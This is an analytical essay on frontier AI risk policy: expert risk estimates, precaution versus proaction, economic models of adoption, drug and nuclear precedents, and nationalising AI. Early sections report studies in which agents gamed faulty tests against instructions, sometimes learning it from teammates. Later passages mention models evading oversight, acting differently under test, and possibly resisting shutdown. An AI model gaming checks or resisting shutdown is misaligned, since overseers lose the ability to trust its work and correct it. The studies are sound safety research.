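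A United Nations scientific panel warned in July 2026 that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities (United Nations, 2026). According to Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026), the panel saw no guarantee against catastrophic harm from AI. The lack of a guarantee reflects uncertainty about the harm, without showing how likely it is.

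Anthropic publishes its own assessments of its models. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains that the August 2026 report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a review of the misalignment section in October. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and less because of safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

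This is some of the best evidence that present models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. But limited capability protects people only until the models improve. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also found that an earlier Anthropic report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. This finding is not evidence of danger, but it leaves a government with little to rely on.

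In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Agents cheated if they wrote code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade, instead of reporting the fault or submitting correct code that failed the test. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time, while 33% of those in teams cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid attributed the gap to a sentence telling the teams that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated.

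In later experiments, teammates also influenced whether agents cheated. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. If a safety plan uses some AI systems to supervise others, the supervisors might pick up the behaviour they are supposed to catch.

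Cheating also varies greatly between models. The security company Gray Swan (2026) ran 25 scenarios for *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Developers can evidently do a lot about the problem, and they have a commercial reason to, since customers don't want to pay for software that only appears to work. None of these agents was trying to harm anyone or escape control. The experiments show that models break explicit rules to get a result that looks like success, but they don't show whether a more capable model would do so when lives were at stake.

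### What experts estimate

The survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, by Katja Grace and colleagues, is the largest of its kind. In late 2023 they wrote to people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals, and about 15% replied. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The average was higher because a minority gave very high figures.

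Wording affected other answers far more. The combined forecasts gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not give even odds that machines could do every occupation until 2116, although the two milestones are nearly the same. People who worry about AI may also have been more likely to reply. The survey shows that concern is common among researchers, but they are experts in building AI systems, not in forecasting.

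Forecasters with accurate records on other subjects have given much lower estimates. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median "superforecaster" put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. Months of argument barely brought the groups closer. The superforecasters' skill may not extend to AI, since Todd finds that they and the public underestimated its recent progress more than other groups did.

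The highest estimates tend to come from individuals. Trout quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who pioneered the methods behind today's AI, as giving a 10% to 20% chance of extinction within three decades, and Dario Amodei as giving a 10% to 25% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that the leading developers were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the odds of extinction above 10% (Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026)). Journalists report such figures because they are striking, so the figures are weak evidence of what experts in general believe.

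The range from 0.38% to 20% is wide, but the gap between private and public losses exists at both ends. At $10 million a life, a 0.38% risk to all Americans is an expected loss of about $12.5 trillion. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million would expect a loss of only $3.3 billion and would have little reason to treat AI differently from other products.

### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most developed case for treating AI like other products. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control. Narayanan and Kapoor also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so people on both sides of the disagreement take risk seriously.

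Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, above all where mistakes are dangerous. After a method is invented, it still has to be turned into useful products, and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers. If AI also spreads slowly, society would see problems on a small scale and have time to correct them.

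They also doubt that greater intelligence automatically brings power. People have always extended their abilities with tools, and they will have AI to help them supervise AI. Even a very capable system has only the access people give it, and engineers already know how to limit access, monitor behaviour and build in automatic shut-offs. A system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with a power grid.

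"AI as Normal Technology" cites self-driving cars as a market that rewarded safety, since Waymo moved cautiously and outlasted less careful rivals. Where the market does not reward safety, the paper proposes regulating each industry separately, as governments did with food. To prevent misuse, it would place most defences outside the model. A request for a marketing email can look the same whether it comes from a business or a fraudster, but an email provider can scan for suspicious messages and links.

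Their alternative to restricting frontier AI is resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. It includes stronger defences for infrastructure, better reporting of accidents and more technical expertise in government. These measures help whether or not the pessimists are right. Restricting powerful AI to a few organisations could reduce resilience, because everyone would depend on the same few models and a single flaw could affect them all. Bengio and colleagues also describe this weakness, noting that a small number of models already support applications in healthcare, finance and education.

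Recent evidence partly supports the claim that high test scores overstate how useful AI models are in practice. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff on any task taken from its own work. But models are catching up with human professionals quickly on some measures. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which tests agents on real freelance projects, the best agent matched or beat a human professional on 2.5% of them. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

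Critics answer that AI is already spreading quickly. Bengio and colleagues report that Americans have adopted AI faster than they did the personal computer or the internet, and that the share of US workers using it rose from 30% to 46% between December 2024 and mid-2025. Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated this objection, arguing that people who have tried a chatbot may use it for only a small part of their work, and that hospitals and power companies remain cautious.

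A stronger reply is that the most dangerous use of AI may not require it to spread. A developer can put a new model to work on its own research the day it finishes training, without persuading any hospital or power company to buy it. If that work produces much more capable systems, the slow adoption that protects people elsewhere offers no protection inside the laboratory. The public also cannot learn from small accidents that the laboratory keeps secret.

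The argument that bad systems will fail early has a similar weakness, because it assumes that a system fails in the same way whether or not the stakes are high. Models that behave differently when they detect a test might look reliable until someone gives them more power. Resilience works very well against fraud, hacking and even many pandemics, but only if enough people and institutions survive to recover.

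Narayanan and Kapoor reply that policy should not rest on dangers whose probability nobody can estimate, especially when the proposed restrictions have definite drawbacks. They are right that the estimates are weak, but that does not make the probability small, and a developer who releases a model is also acting on a guess.

The two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with some of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI escapes control within a few years. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it reached a strong form of human-level generality, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived and people deployed it in the near future. They also agreed that governments should watch for a secret, rapid acceleration of AI research. They still disagree mainly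 about how soon such systems will arrive and whether the world will then have years or only months to adapt.

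## When is precaution justified?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to restrictions on AI that are based on dangers whose probability nobody can estimate. But supporters of the precautionary principle think that if a danger is serious enough, a government should guard against it before anyone can prove that it is real. Critics reply that precaution also causes deaths, and economists have estimated how many it has caused in a few industries.

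### A weak principle and a strong one

In 1992, governments at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro adopted a weak form of the precautionary principle. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, a government may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as its reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" when there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage. But it can still decide that a measure isn't worth its cost. GDRC's *The Rio Declaration*, a commentary, describes Principle 15 as the first worldwide codification of the precautionary approach.

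The strong form of the precautionary principle dates from 1998, when about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. Their statement, published by the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not. It calls for precautions even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and it sets no limit on their cost. Under the statement, whoever proposes the activity "should bear the burden of proof".

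Applied to AI, the weak form would let a government require safety tests before anyone had shown that a model could escape human control. Under the strong form, a developer would have to show that a model was safe before building it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, argues that AI could in theory call for precautionary regulation because scientists still disagree about the threat. It complains that opponents of regulation use the same disagreement to justify ignoring calls for action, an excuse the Rio Declaration rules out for environmental damage.

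In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak form of the principle. He calls it a truism, but a useful one, because nearly a fifth of Americans had told pollsters that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until its dangers were certain. He rejects the strong form, which he takes to require regulation of any possible danger to health or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost.

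He objects that this rule forbids every option, including doing nothing. Slow drug approval protects patients from bad medicines but also delays good ones. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. When the US government considered a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, estimates of the lives it would save ranged from five a year to more than a hundred. But the cost of meeting the limit might have driven some people to private wells, which can contain even more arsenic. Similarly, a ban on frontier AI would reduce the risk of losing control of it, but it might delay cures or hand the lead to a less careful country. Both the ban and its absence carry a possible risk to health, so the strong rule forbids both.

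Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice new dangers more than familiar ones, and losses more than gains they never received. That could lead them to exaggerate the danger from AI, since deaths from cancer are familiar and an AI takeover would be new. But he also notes that people worry most about disasters that come easily to mind, and nobody can remember an AI catastrophe. The biases he describes could therefore lead people to fear AI too little as well as too much.

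Defenders of the principle think Sunstein has attacked an unusually extreme version. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* points out that most formulations apply only to severe dangers, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs argues that shifting the burden of proof makes companies research their products' risks before anyone gets hurt, without requiring them to eliminate all risk.

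Sachs's argument applies fairly well to AI, because developers hold most of the evidence about their own models. As Sunstein says, much depends on what they would have to prove. A developer can show, for example, that a model gave novices no significant help with a virus in a particular set of tests. But a rule requiring proof that a model will never contribute to a disaster would amount to a ban, because no developer could provide that proof.

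### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower rule in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). He starts from maximin, a rule that compares the worst outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin ignores probabilities, so anyone who always followed it would never cross a road to buy bread. Gardiner borrows from the philosopher John Rawls to limit it to cases that meet four conditions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises:

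- Nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
- Those outcomes are realistic.

The table applies maximin to frontier AI.

| Option | If frontier AI would be safe | If frontier AI would escape control |
|---|---|---|
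| Free development | Benefits arrive early | Possible extinction |
| A pause that works | Benefits arrive late, and some people die waiting | Researchers find the flaw in time |
| A permanent ban that works | Benefits never arrive | No catastrophe from AI |
| A pause or ban that a rival ignores | Benefits arrive, mostly from the rival | Possible extinction |

Maximin favours an effective pause or ban over free development. If a rival ignores the restriction, or if researchers learn nothing during a pause, the worst outcome is the same as under free development, and maximin gives no reason to prefer restraint. Gardiner's rule therefore can't justify a restriction until someone shows that the restriction would reduce the danger.

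The least contested condition for precaution is that the probabilities are unknown. Estimates of the chance of extinction vary widely, and nobody can check them. Someone who trusts the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% could consider it precise enough for an ordinary cost-benefit calculation, but that calculation would also favour great caution.

**Little interest in further gains.** People disagree most about this condition. In Jones's models, well-off people gain little from becoming much richer but a lot from living longer. A healthy 30-year-old with a good income might be content with the present world for another decade, but someone with a fatal illness would not, nor would many people in poor countries.

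A rival rule, minimax regret, takes missed benefits into account. It picks the option that could leave us least far behind the best choice in hindsight. Suppose a permanent ban is worth 0 whether or not AI is safe, while free development is worth 2,000 if AI is safe and −1,000 if it is not. Maximin chooses the ban, whose worst outcome is 0. Minimax regret chooses free development, which could leave us 1,000 behind the best choice, while the ban could leave us 2,000 behind. If the alternative to free development is instead a pause that loses only 100 of the 2,000 and prevents the disaster, both rules choose the pause.

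Precaution is justified only if the outcome it is meant to prevent is unacceptable and the outcome it guarantees is acceptable. Almost everyone agrees that extinction is unacceptable. A pause guarantees several more years of the present world, which most people already tolerate even though 170,000 people die each day. A permanent ban might guarantee permanent stagnation, which Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe, and enforcing the ban might require a worldwide police state.

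**Realistic outcomes.** Narayanan and Kapoor most strongly dispute that this condition is met, since they expect people to stay in control of AI as they did with electricity. The philosopher David Resnik, whose work the encyclopedia discusses, points out that a threat can be plausible without being probable. He would judge plausibility partly by whether the scientific argument is coherent and whether there are precedents. Loss of control has no precedent, but there is a coherent account of how it could happen, and models have evaded oversight in laboratory tests. That seems enough to make it a realistic outcome, though it doesn't establish how probable it is.

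The conditions therefore support an effective pause much more strongly than a permanent ban. Some philosophers doubt that these conditions capture precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that navigators' safety practices match our intuitions better than Gardiner's rule does, and that these practices cannot be ranked from weak to strong. For AI, this would suggest looking at particular safeguards, such as staged releases, before deciding how precautionary to be in general.

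### The proactionary principle

Max More, a philosopher who advocates using technology to overcome human limits, wrote an alternative to the precautionary principle after a 2004 conference on it. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) starts from the freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a technology. Under this principle, officials should count the benefits that would be lost to a restriction, treat natural and technological risks alike, and deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones. They should restrict an activity only if the potential harm is severe and significantly probable, and they should set a date to reconsider the restriction.

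More argues that widespread precaution in the past would have deprived people of electricity, X-rays and chlorinated water. That may be true of a rule requiring proof that no harm will result, but it is much less plausible for the Rio version, because a ban on chlorination would hardly have counted as cost-effective.

His principle can be used to argue both for and against restricting AI. It puts proven threats ahead of hypothetical ones, which counts against restrictions, since an AI catastrophe is still hypothetical. But it also puts irreversible harm ahead of temporary harm, and extinction is irreversible. It is unclear whether a 0.38% chance of extinction counts as "significant probability". An airline would ground any plane with that chance of crashing, while an investor might ignore a 0.38% chance of losing money.

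More does not oppose every safeguard. In a comment on the blog post *The rise of AI: beware binary thinking* (2023), he wrote that his own essay on AI had listed measures that would slow development compared with doing nothing, and that he wanted to avoid "dangerous and damaging regulation". He and the Wingspread group differ most over who loses when the evidence is weak. For frontier AI, the evidence is weak on both sides, so under either rule the outcome would depend largely on who has to prove their case.

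### Gradual adoption

Economists can avoid assigning a burden of proof by asking how fast society should adopt a technology while still learning how dangerous it is. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors. Each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster.

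Society initially assigns a probability µ to a disaster coming. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate of λ a year, so µ falls with each year that passes without one. When a disaster arrives, it damages every sector using the new technology, and the damage is greater if the technology is more powerful. The sectors would then like to switch back to the old technology, but each has a probability η of being stuck with the new one. As an example, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to give up language models even after learning that they harmed students.

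A sector should switch as soon as

α*Q*₁ − *Q*₀ > µλη × [*Q*₀ ÷ (ρ − *g*₀) + (δ − α)*Q*₁ ÷ (ρ − *g*₁)]

Here *Q*₀ and *Q*₁ are the quality of the old and new technologies, and *g*₀ and *g*₁ are their growth rates. The sector's output with the new technology is α*Q*₁, the damage in a disaster is δ*Q*₁, and ρ is the discount rate. The left side is the extra output from switching now. The brackets contain what a stuck sector would lose for ever, which is the old technology's output plus any damage beyond what the new technology produces.

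In the paper's example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors would be stuck, and the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. The table, calculated from the paper's formula, gives the share of sectors that should have switched if no disaster has happened yet.

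| Year | Remaining chance of a disaster | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | None | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | All | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | All | All |

Adoption starts slowly and accelerates once society is fairly sure that the technology is safe. Surprisingly, after the first couple of decades, the more productive technology should spread more slowly. This is partly because the damage in a stuck sector grows with the technology. A permanent loss that starts at $1 a year is equivalent to losing $71 today if it grows at 2.6% a year, and $500 if it grows at 3.8%. Waiting also matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. Missing the first year of benefits forfeits about 1.4% of their total value at the lower growth rate and 0.2% at the higher one. Bostrom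 used similar reasoning in 2003 to argue that safety should come before speed.

These results depend on several assumptions. If the damage in a sector is smaller than the output from the new technology, faster growth is a reason to adopt it faster. The model also works only if the growth rate is below the discount rate, so with a 4% discount rate it can't handle the 10% growth that Jones considers. Perhaps most importantly, the model assumes that the technology improves at the same pace however few sectors use it, so it supports slower use of AI but gives no direct reason to slow its development. In practice, slower use would probably slow development too, because developers need the income from its use.

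Acemoglu and Lensman expect private firms to adopt a new technology too quickly, since they bear only part of the damage. A tax on each sector equal to the expected damage its firms ignore would correct this, but a government may not know enough to set it. If every sector were taxed at the same rate, harmful uses could still be adopted before safer ones, because some of them, such as spreading disinformation on social media, may also be very profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that a government could instead ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leave the others free to use it.

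### What if people learn only by using AI?

In the model above, society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead assumes that harm is discovered only through use and is easier to spot when use is wider, so society learns nothing by waiting.

His model has two periods. Suppose that using AI everywhere brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if AI turns out to be harmful, damage of 3. The second period counts 90% as much as the first. With these illustrative numbers, his assumptions lead to the following choices for the first period.

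| Chance that AI is harmful | If people can stop using it | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Use it everywhere | Use it everywhere |
| 30% | Use it everywhere | Use it in about 60% of cases |
| 40% | Use it everywhere | Don't use it |
| 50% | Don't use it | Don't use it |

If there is a 40% chance that AI is harmful, society should expect to lose from it in the first period. Society should still try AI if it can stop, because there is a 60% chance of discovering that AI is harmless and benefiting from it afterwards. If society can't stop, trying AI is too dangerous.

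Developers find some dangerous abilities in the laboratory, but many ordinary faults appear only when millions of people use a model. Gans assumes that universal use would be certain to reveal any harm, which is too optimistic if a model behaves well until it has enough power to do serious damage. His argument works best for faults that appear early and that people can correct.

### Drug approval

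Thalidomide is the standard example of justified caution. The sedative went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and later in dozens of other countries, where pregnant women took it for nausea. It caused severe defects in at least 10,000 children, many of whom died soon after birth. In the United States, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking the company that had applied to sell the drug for more safety data, and never approved it. At West Germany's rate, the United States would have had more than 10,000 cases. It had 17 known cases, caused by samples the company had given to doctors and by pills bought abroad.

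Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. It also ended a rule that let a drug go on sale if the FDA didn't object in time. The number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year to about 16. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that patients had lost far more from the missing drugs than they had saved by avoiding useless ones. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their spending on medicines.

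The thalidomide case and Peltzman's estimate, which people often set against each other, concern different rules. Kelsey stopped thalidomide with powers from a 1938 law, while Peltzman measured the effect of the requirements that Congress added afterwards. The basic safety check may have been worth having, and the later requirements may still have gone too far.

Peltzman probably blamed the law for too much of the decline. In 1978 the economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which introduced milder controls. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States, but also about threefold in Britain. Peltzman also judged a drug's value by what people paid for it, which is a poor guide when neither doctors nor patients can tell whether the drug works.

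The right amount of caution also depends on the disease. The FDA's usual statistical standard gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. In 2019 Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated which standard would do the least harm, counting both bad drugs approved and good drugs refused. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, they would accept a chance of 24% to 28%. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, they would accept only 1.2% to 1.5%. A single standard can therefore be too strict for some drugs and too lenient for others, and a single standard for every use of AI would probably have the same fault.

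### Nuclear shutdowns

After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Japan gradually closed all its nuclear power stations and burned imported fossil fuels instead. Electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that people used less electricity as a result, and that more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities with 28% of the population. If the rate was the same in the rest of the country, the total was about 4,600.

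The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from the Fukushima accident, but the evacuation killed more than a thousand people, many of them old or ill. Neidell and colleagues conclude that closing the nuclear power stations killed more people than the accident did. Their estimate leaves out deaths from the added air pollution, and it doesn't subtract deaths from any other accident the closures may have prevented. A short closure for inspections might still have been sensible, since much of the harm came from keeping nearly every reactor shut for years.

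Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors in 2011 and the last three in 2023. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data to estimate how each power station would have run without the closures. Coal and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The economists put the cost at about $12 billion a year, mostly because air pollution caused some 1,100 additional deaths a year. The version they published in 2022 gives a lower estimate of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. They concluded that only someone who greatly overestimated the danger of nuclear accidents could think the closures worthwhile.

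These studies support Sunstein's point that a precaution against one danger can increase another. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI, Winter and Bullock acknowledge that calls to prevent speculative AI risks can closely resemble the calls to regulate nuclear energy, which arguably deprived the world of cheap and clean power. But economists could work out the harm from closing reactors because they knew how many people coal smoke kills and had decades of data on reactor accidents, whereas nobody has comparable figures for superintelligence.

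### How common are false alarms?

Disputes about precaution often concern how frequently governments restrict something that later proves harmless. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged cases for a 2013 European Environment Agency report, *Late lessons from early warnings*. They accepted only four as false alarms that had led to regulation: food irradiation, the sweetener saccharin, southern corn leaf blight, and the swine flu that the US government feared in 1976. In the other cases, the danger was real, scientists were still debating it, no government had regulated it, or the issue was one risk replacing another.

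The swine flu case shows that a false alarm can hurt people. The US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came, and the vaccine gave roughly one in 100,000 of them Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis.

Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for cases that other writers, many of them critics of regulation, had called false alarms, and found that only four of the 88 were mistaken precautions. This shows that critics often choose poor examples, but it doesn't mean that only about 5% of all precautions are mistaken, because the cases weren't a sample of precautionary decisions and didn't include mistakes nobody had noticed. Mistaken restrictions can go unnoticed because companies have little reason to keep studying a product they can't sell.

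Their definition also leaves out much of what worries Sunstein. Even if the German reactor closures killed more people than they saved, they would not count as a false alarm, since nuclear accidents do happen. The same is true of a safety rule that delays a good drug by five years.

The agency's report contains much more evidence of governments acting too late, but its editors chose those cases because the warnings had gone unheeded. In the best-known case, a British factory inspector warned about asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. Asbestos-related diseases still kill about 5,000 people there each year. Such cases show that governments are not always too cautious, but they can't show whether excessive caution or delay is more common.

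### What carries over to AI?

The United States avoided most of the harm from thalidomide partly because other countries tried the drug first. By the time Kelsey had delayed it for a year, doctors in West Germany and Australia had noticed the birth defects. Adoption was gradual by accident, and this let one country learn from another's disaster. Gradual adoption can work for AI when the harm is local, as with a bad system for deciding who gets welfare payments, but not if the first serious failure affects the whole world.

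The mistakes in these industries had limits. Thalidomide stopped harming newborns within about a year of its withdrawal. Japan began restarting reactors in 2015. A drug the FDA delays can still save patients later, though not those who have already died. Even Germany, which is dismantling its reactors, could build new ones at great expense. Because people survived these mistakes, they could count the victims and change the rules.

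A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did for all users of two models in June 2026, so Gans's case for learning through use is fairly strong for such models. Once a developer publishes a model's files, nobody can recall every copy, so Acemoglu and Lensman's case for waiting applies. It applies even more strongly to a system that might resist being switched off.

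Restraint could also be irreversible, particularly if the authority enforcing a worldwide ban became too powerful to remove. More's proposal to set a date for reconsidering each restriction would reduce that risk, but a government could keep renewing the restriction out of habit.

The history of drug and reactor regulation gives good reason to count the people who die because of caution, but it does little to help estimate the chance of a disaster that nobody survives. Waiting for clearer evidence is also dangerous, because governments may need years to hire experts and learn how to test AI models. Winter and Bullock warn that if governments start only once the risks and benefits are "unmistakable", it will probably be too late for a proportionate response.

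## Would national control make AI safer?

A government takeover of frontier AI would probably stop American companies from cutting corners to beat one another, and it might keep the most dangerous models away from criminals. It could also alarm rival states and give a few officials power that nobody could take back. The most detailed comparison so far tentatively argues against a single state project.

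### The case for taking control

A government has a reason to be careful that a company lacks. In the earlier example of a model with a 1% chance of killing every American, the shareholders' expected loss was $10 billion and the public's was $33 trillion. A government that cared equally about all its citizens would count the whole $33 trillion. Real officials also care about winning elections and may give little weight to deaths abroad, but voters can at least remove them.

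The best-known plan for a government-led project comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the growth model described earlier. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that the US government would run some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, probably in partnership with the companies. He did not trust a start-up to protect its models from Chinese spies or to command a superintelligence. He saw the matter as urgent because superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2025).

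In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) takes no position on whether to centralise, but points out a clear advantage of a single project, which could set one list of danger thresholds and would have no domestic competitor. Several companies have promised to stop if a model shows certain dangerous abilities, but competition weakens such promises. Anthropic's policy at the time, for example, allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was overtaking it.

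The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett made a broader case for national control of AI in Singapore's *Business Times* in May 2026. On safety, as Khanna recounts it, they compare AI with nuclear technology, which states control because it can destroy cities as well as supply clean power. They also argue that a handful of companies could turn their wealth into political influence, and that the public deserves a dividend because it paid for much of the early research and produced the training data. Khanna answers that uranium can be guarded, but AI methods and downloadable models have already spread to millions of laptops. He concedes that the nuclear comparison works better for frontier models, and that nationalised laboratories might build safer AI, though more slowly.

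In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) proposes that the US government take over the AI companies without paying their owners. It would use the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry for national defence. He mentions researchers' fears of extinction, but also the loss of white-collar jobs and his distrust of the men in charge. The plan would meet legal obstacles, since the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property, and in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. A seizure would also give the companies' models to the security state, although Ackerman dislikes how deeply the companies are embedding themselves in it.

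Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a 50% public stake would do more to share the profits than to reduce the danger. If a new model earned $20 billion, the public would get half, which would give the government a reason to approve its release. With enough voting shares, officials could also block a release, but a regulator can do that without owning anything, and a tax can share profits without giving anyone control of a model. Sharing the profits may be fair, but that is a separate question from whether state control is safer.

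### One Western project or several?

In the Forethought note on centralisation, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare a single Western AGI project with several competing ones. They look at racing at home, racing with China, theft, and the concentration of power.

With only one project, no Western company has to hurry to beat another. But teams inside the project might still compete, and a regulator could restrain several companies without merging them. Competition can also make companies safer, because they examine each other's models for faults, publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, and try to sell products that customers can rely on. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single project would reduce domestic racing, though perhaps not by much.

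National control would have an uncertain effect on the race with China, because both countries might speed up. China might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that the race would intensify.

A single project would have fewer security systems to protect and could draw on the government's expertise. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) put today's AI companies at level two or three of a five-level security scale, on which only the top level withstands a determined operation by a well-resourced state. But a single project would also be a more valuable target, so spies would try harder and start earlier. If it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies had. The government could instead provide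 strong security to several companies, or require it of them. Hadshar and Davidson think centralising would make theft harder but attract more attempts, so they expect it to do more to stop criminals and weaker states than to stop China.

They are most confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would hold more resources than any one company does now, and fewer outsiders would have both the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best models widely, so everyone else would be weaker by comparison. It would also work more closely with the White House, since a president can supervise one project more easily than five. How much power it gained would depend on its design.

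Hadshar and Davidson tentatively judge centralisation harmful. Its benefits look small to them because rules for several companies could achieve much of the same safety and security. Its main danger is that a group could use advanced AI to seize power and might never lose it. They say they have seen no design that comes close to preventing this.

Hadshar and Davidson's judgement depends on how likely AI is to escape human control, which they put below 10%. Suppose, for illustration, that one project would remove a tenth of that risk but add two percentage points to the risk of dictatorship. If the two outcomes are equally bad, someone should support the project only if they put the risk of losing control above 20%. At 5%, the project would reduce that risk by only half a point, while at 50% it would reduce it by five. Hadshar and Davidson also say they would be wrong if several companies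 proved impossible to secure, if regulation failed to restrain them, or if China lacked the chips to respond.

They reject the argument that centralisation will happen anyway. As training gets more expensive, fewer companies can afford it, but a second developer can still make money if the revenue from AGI is more than double the training cost. The armed forces could also work closely with several private companies, as they do when buying weapons.

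### Would a state project provoke its rivals?

Katzke and Futerman accept the usual assumptions behind a state race and argue that they make racing a mistake. People who want the United States to race assume that the first state to build superintelligence could defeat every other, even nuclear powers, and that governments understand this. If so, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack its data centres before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small.

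A US project to build superintelligence could avoid provoking an attack if its rivals didn't grasp what superintelligence meant, but then the United States would have no race to win. It could work in secret, but its use of electricity, chips and researchers would be hard to hide. Rivals might also decide not to attack if they expected to win themselves, but that would require a race so close that nobody had time for safety. Espionage creates a similar problem, because China could erase the American lead by stealing the models, but would have more reason to attack if it couldn't steal them.

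These assumptions also make loss of control more likely. If AI improved gradually, other states could keep up, so a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in ability. Such a leap would leave researchers very little time to learn how to control the new system.

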